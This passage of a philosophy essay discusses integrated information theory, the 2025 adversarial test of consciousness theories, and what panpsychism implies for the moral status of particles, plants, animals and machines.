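Tononi's integrated information theory differs from ordinary panpsychism. On this theory, particles lose their own experience when they become part of a more integrated whole, so their experiences can't make up yours, as constitutive panpsychists believe they do. The theory fits best with fusion views such as Mørch's. It also implies that a heap of sand isn't conscious, although its molecules may be. Because it ties consciousness to how a system is organised, someone could accept it without believing that mass or charge is a form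 of experience. In Nautilus, Christof Koch, one of its best-known supporters, distinguishes it from the idea that everything has a soul.

### The 2025 test

Supporters of integrated information theory and of global workspace theory agreed on an experiment and wrote down in advance what each theory predicted. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in Nature in 2025. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols. Each image was easy to see and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with MRI scanners, with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and with electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

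| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reflect what people see? | The back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex as well | Mostly the back. Prefrontal activity reflected the kind of image but not, for example, whose face it was |
| How long does it last? | As long as the image is visible | A burst when the image appears and another when it goes | Activity at the back lasted as predicted. The second burst was mostly missing |
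| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back of the cortex, throughout | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Frontal and visual areas did. The lasting synchrony at the back didn't appear |

The experiment did not find the synchrony that integrated information theory predicted. This is a serious problem for a theory that ties consciousness to integration, though its supporters can point out that surgeons place electrodes where a patient needs them, which may not be where the synchrony is. The experiment also did not find the second burst of activity that global workspace theory predicted when an image vanishes. That is an equally serious problem, because experience changes at that moment.

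In 2023, before the final paper, the collaborators presented early results, and some press reports treated integrated information theory as the leader. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had tested only side claims, which other theories could share, and not the theory as a whole. They also mentioned its panpsychist commitments and worried about its influence on decisions about coma patients and abortion. Chalmers and others who doubted the theory thought the label was far too strong. The critics and Tononi's side argued the matter again in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. In February 2026, *The Hardest Problem* (Parshall, 2026) still mentioned "accusations of pseudoscience" when introducing the whole field.

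Implying that atoms are conscious doesn't make integrated information theory pseudoscience. If panpsychism solves the philosophical problem, as some of its supporters believe, that implication counts in the theory's favour. The complaint that the experiment tested only side claims is stronger. Nobody in the experiment measured Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, and nobody could have. Calculating it exactly requires comparing the ways a system can be divided, and even a roundworm's 302 neurons can be split into two groups in about 4 × 10^90 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The predictions depended on both the theory and assumptions about how neurons at the back of the brain connect, so Tononi could blame those assumptions for the failure, and a critic could credit them with the successes.

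We therefore learn very little about panpsychism from the experiment. A physicalist could accept every success of integrated information theory as a discovery about brains and still deny that an atom feels anything. Goff can likewise accept the theory's failures, since he holds in *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2018) that neuroscientists' findings are neutral between materialism, dualism and panpsychism.

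Future experiments could matter more to emergent panpsychists. Goff suggests that if a brain has powers of its own, neuroscientists should eventually find functions that its electrical and chemical processes don't fully produce. If these were found only at the front of the brain, that would be strong evidence that consciousness is located there. He thinks it is much too early to rule this out, since a single point in a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. Researchers have since mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, but a wiring map alone doesn't show whether known processes account for everything the brain does. Such a discovery would refute Carroll and be a problem for most physicalists. Dualists who believe that the mind acts on the brain would welcome it just as much, and it would give them no reason to think that electrons feel anything.

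## What panpsychism implies for moral status

It may be that no experiment can show whether an electron feels anything, but the answer could still affect how people ought to act. Most people think it is wrong to kick a dog for fun and harmless to kick a stone, because the dog feels it and the stone doesn't. Philosophers say that something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that we need a good reason to harm it. Panpsychists who explain the difference between dogs and stones in this way face an awkward argument:

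1. Anything that has experience has moral status.
2. If panpsychism is true, fundamental things such as electrons have experience.
3. So if panpsychism is true, electrons have moral status.

If every collection of particles is also conscious, as Goff once argued, and experience is enough for moral status, then rocks and tables have moral status. Panpsychists must either accept that all matter has moral status or deny that experience alone is enough for it.

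*If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* (Roelofs and Kuske, 2024) surveys views on what panpsychism implies for moral status. David Skrbina welcomes the conclusion that all things "possess intrinsic value". Goff is more uneasy. Many vegans think it wrong to kill conscious creatures, and he asks "what is there left to eat?" if plants are conscious too.

Morozov (2025) argues in *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism* (in Russian) that the problem is a serious obstacle to panpsychism, because every solution either has implausible consequences or weakens the reasons for being a panpsychist. But most of us are sure that electrons don't matter morally because we assume they feel nothing, so using that certainty to show that they feel nothing is circular.

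### Counting only good and bad feelings

Panpsychists can most simply avoid extending moral status to everything by limiting it to beings capable of pleasant or unpleasant experience. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre traces the problem to the word "sentient", which can mean able to have any experience at all or able to feel pleasure or pain. If moral status requires the ability to feel pleasure or pain, panpsychism alone doesn't show that even oysters and fruit flies have it.

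Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, disagrees. He thinks a being must be conscious to matter morally, but needn't be able to enjoy or suffer anything. If a botanist could see, think and want to finish her study of mosses, but had never felt pleasure or displeasure, it would surely still be wrong to kill her because she was in the way. Roelofs and Kuske describe a wider standard that would protect her, on which any experience that gives its subject a reason to act is enough for moral status.

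Either standard excludes electrons only if they lack the relevant kind of experience. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, doubt that constitutive panpsychists can assume that electrons lack it. They imagine that Jane falls downstairs and breaks a bone. On the constitutive view, someone who knew all about her particles and their experiences could in principle deduce her pain. Gottlieb and Fischer don't see how this would be possible unless some of those experiences already felt good or bad.

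Roelofs and Kuske reply that unpleasantness might come from blending or arranging experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Panpsychists who think that a few simple qualities can yield both the taste of mint and the sight of red have no special reason to reject this. Those who agree with Strawson that nothing wholly new in kind can emerge will find it harder to accept, since being bad for someone looks like a new kind of property.

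The behaviour of electrons doesn't show what they feel. Two electrons repel each other, and we could describe this as avoiding the pain of being close or as seeking the pleasure of being apart. Roelofs and Kuske suggest that if nothing favours one description over the other, that may be some evidence that electrons feel neither. This seems reasonable for a panpsychist who expects feelings to match behaviour, but someone convinced by the case of Jane will conclude only that we can't tell whether electrons feel pleasure or pain.

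### Counting only unified subjects

Another reply is that only unified subjects such as people and dogs have moral status, not particles or heaps of particles. Most panpsychists can easily exclude heaps such as rocks, because they think a rock has no experience of its own. Particles are harder to exclude, because on most versions of panpsychism each electron is a unified subject. On the fusion view, particles in a conscious brain have no separate experience, but particles outside brains still do.

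In *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, Coleman (2025) asks about the subjects inside us. If small subjects make up a person, they may have lives of their own that could go well or badly.

Suppose you have a toothache, and every group of particles in the relevant part of your brain is a subject with its own pain. One extra particle would roughly double the number of sufferers, because adding it to each existing group would make a new group. A patient with a slightly larger brain would then have an enormously stronger claim to treatment. Roelofs's idea that a whole and its parts can share an experience may avoid this, because we could count one pain however many subjects had it.

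The combination problem affects ethics as well as metaphysics. Without an account of when small subjects make up a larger one, panpsychists can't say whether a tree, an ant colony or a computer is a subject we could harm or only a collection of smaller subjects.

### Counting complexity or interests

Panpsychists could also accept that electrons have moral status but say they have very little. Gottlieb and Fischer discuss two ways of doing this. We could give less weight to an electron's pain than to an equal pain in a person, or we could give equal pains equal weight and argue that an electron can't feel nearly as much as a person.

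To give an electron's pain less weight than a person's, we need a morally relevant difference between them. One may be that electrons are replaceable. If a rosemary bush dies, another can take its place, but a new child doesn't replace one who died. Gottlieb and Fischer ask what makes a child irreplaceable. If it is having a point of view, then under panpsychism electrons are irreplaceable too. If it is self-awareness, young babies may be replaceable.

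Under the other approach, duration matters. An electron that has existed since soon after the Big Bang has lasted about 170 million times as long as an eighty-year human life. If it has felt something throughout, even very faint feelings could add up to more than a person's. They might also be too faint for that, and nobody has any way to find out.

The Australian panpsychist philosopher Freya Mathews holds that having interests depends on being alive. A heat-seeking missile responds to heat, but it doesn't matter to the missile whether it hits anything, because it has no goals of its own. An organism works to keep itself alive, so things can go well or badly for it.

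Mathews's standard excludes electrons and includes bacteria, but biological goals aren't always what matters to a conscious being. Roelofs and Kuske point out that contraception defeats the biological goal of reproducing and is often wonderful for the people who use it. It would also be strange to ignore an electron's agony, if it could feel any, because the electron wasn't alive.

### Separating moral status from consciousness

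Millidge argued in 2025 that moral status and consciousness are somewhat distinct. He thinks there is something it is like to be each thing, but that in most cases this experience is empty. If everything has a point of view, he reasons, merely having one can't matter much. Frankish, who isn't a panpsychist, draws a similar conclusion about panpsychism: "A property so ubiquitous cannot in itself have any ethical significance."

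Millidge thinks evolution gave us reason to care about our relatives and anyone we can usefully cooperate with. Empathy lets us extend that concern, especially when life is comfortable, to foreigners, to animals, even to shrimp, and in time to many AI systems. He also wants ethics to be reciprocal, so we should oppose an AI trying to kill us, however rich its inner life. He admits he doesn't yet have all the answers.

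The inference from "experience is everywhere" to "experience is unimportant" is weak. If experience were everywhere, your toothache would hurt just as much, and other people would have the same reason to help. At most, the argument shows that merely having experience can't be what separates the things we should protect from the things we needn't.

Cooperation and empathy also seem a poor basis for moral status, since an abandoned baby matters even if no one cooperates or sympathises with it. Millidge himself seems to rely on experience when he calls much meat production "extremely immoral" because animals have real and complex experiences. His position may therefore be that the content of experience matters and that rocks have no such content.

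The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* describes views on which moral standing depends on desires or agency that need not be conscious. Panpsychists can accept such a view, but Roelofs and Kuske doubt that many will want to, because the case for panpsychism depends on treating consciousness as something deep and important.

Panpsychists may even be better placed than physicalists to keep the link between consciousness and moral status. One argument against the link is that if physicalism is true, there may be no fact about whether some creatures are conscious, so whether they matter morally can't depend on consciousness. Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* defends the link against this argument, but panpsychists who deny that there are borderline cases of consciousness do not face it.

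### Tomasik and the very large number of atoms

Tomasik draws the opposite conclusion to Millidge's. He thinks suffering, like consciousness, comes in degrees, and that an electron moving away from another has an extremely faint trace of what an animal has when it avoids injury. In *Is there suffering in fundamental physics?*, he argues that these traces could matter enormously because there are so many of them.

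The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms, and the Earth has about 10^10 people. We can multiply the number of atoms by a weight for how much each one's suffering counts, where a person's counts as 1. The weights in this table are made up.

| Weight of one atom | Total for all the atoms | Compared with 10^10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-60 | 10^20 | Ten billion times as much |
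| 10^-70 | 10^10 | The same |
| 10^-80 | 1 | As much as one person |

All three weights are so close to zero that nobody has an intuition about which is right, yet the choice among them determines whether humanity counts for almost nothing or for nearly all that matters. The same calculation is more useful for insects, because biologists can at least study how they learn and respond to injury, which gives us some basis for choosing a weight. If an insect counts for a billionth as much as a person, the 10^19 insects on Earth count for about as much as all the people.

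Tomasik acknowledges a deeper problem with the method, which is that the result depends on the unit of moral weight. Suppose you are unsure whether atoms matter slightly or not at all. If you fix a person's weight at 1 and average the two possibilities, atoms dominate. If you instead fix an atom's weight at 1, a person counts for infinitely more on the view that atoms don't matter, so people dominate. He doesn't think any fact settles which unit to use. In practice he suggests giving 10% of his resources to clear cases such as the suffering of higher animals, 25% to insects and similar creatures, 40% to future digital minds and 25% to the most speculative possibilities, including physics.

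Gottlieb and Fischer accept that electrons may matter, but deny that this gives us any reason to act differently. When an electron meets a positron, the two can destroy each other and produce light. Being destroyed is good for the electron if its future would have been miserable, and bad for it if its future would have been pleasant. Nobody knows which, so the possible benefits and harms give us no reason to cause or prevent it. Gottlieb and Fischer compare electrons to conscious aliens too far away for us ever to affect.

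Tomasik thinks people reach this conclusion too quickly, because further thought might reveal that suffering and happiness in physics aren't evenly balanced. He is right that our ignorance needn't be permanent. But he also thinks happiness is about as likely to outweigh suffering as the reverse, and he calls trying to find out which physical processes involve less suffering almost absurd at present. Until someone has an idea of how to begin, Gottlieb and Fischer's argument is stronger. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, accepts that nobody can rule out suffering in bacteria or basic physics, but argues that there are reasons to doubt it.

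### Plants and animals

Panpsychists disagree about plants because they disagree about combination. Goff suggests that a plant growing towards the light is expressing "its own desire and conscious drive for life". Mørch, drawing on integrated information theory, thinks a plant is more like a society than an individual, since its cells are probably more integrated than the whole. Shani, who links more developed consciousness to systems that build and maintain an inner domain, leaves the question open. Millidge imagines that plants have brief flashes of sensation and slowly building pressures such as dryness or heat.

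Even if a plant is a subject, it may not be able to suffer. Roelofs and Kuske note that when a gardener grafts a cut branch onto another tree, the branch's leaves seem to function as before. They also note that injured tissue doesn't hurt people when an anaesthetic blocks the signals to the brain. Brains weigh one need against another, which gives us some basis for telling pleasure from displeasure, and plants have nothing similar.

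There is much more agreement about animals. Roelofs and Kuske observe that the main versions of panpsychism all attribute consciousness to everything with a nervous system, and they think a typical panpsychist would be confident that insects have moral status but unsure about plants. Koch thinks it probably feels like something to be a bee, and perhaps even a bacterium. Such views could make panpsychists more cautious about farming insects, for example, but to learn what insects find painful, they need the same evidence from behaviour, anatomy and evolution as everyone else.

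### Machines

The disagreement about machines is just as wide. Millidge thinks any system with a suitably mind-like structure has a corresponding inner life, whatever it is made of, though he notes that current language models lack long-term memory. Supporters of integrated information theory disagree. Tononi and Koch (2014) argue in *Consciousness* that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing" even if it faithfully simulated a human brain, because consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) found in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* that, under the theory, a simple system and a basic computer simulating it exactly would not have the same experience. Koch allows that a machine with circuits built more like a brain's might be conscious. However, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues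 (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems, so these conclusions extrapolate from small models.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to life in *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, an essay that Noema published in January 2026. He argues that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a kind of computation, which he doubts. He thinks experience probably depends on how living bodies keep themselves alive, but he admits that he has no decisive argument and doesn't rule out artificial consciousness. Panpsychism by itself is compatible with all of these views. If it is true, the electrons in a computer have experience whether the computer is running a language model or switched off, but that doesn't settle whether the computer itself is a subject.
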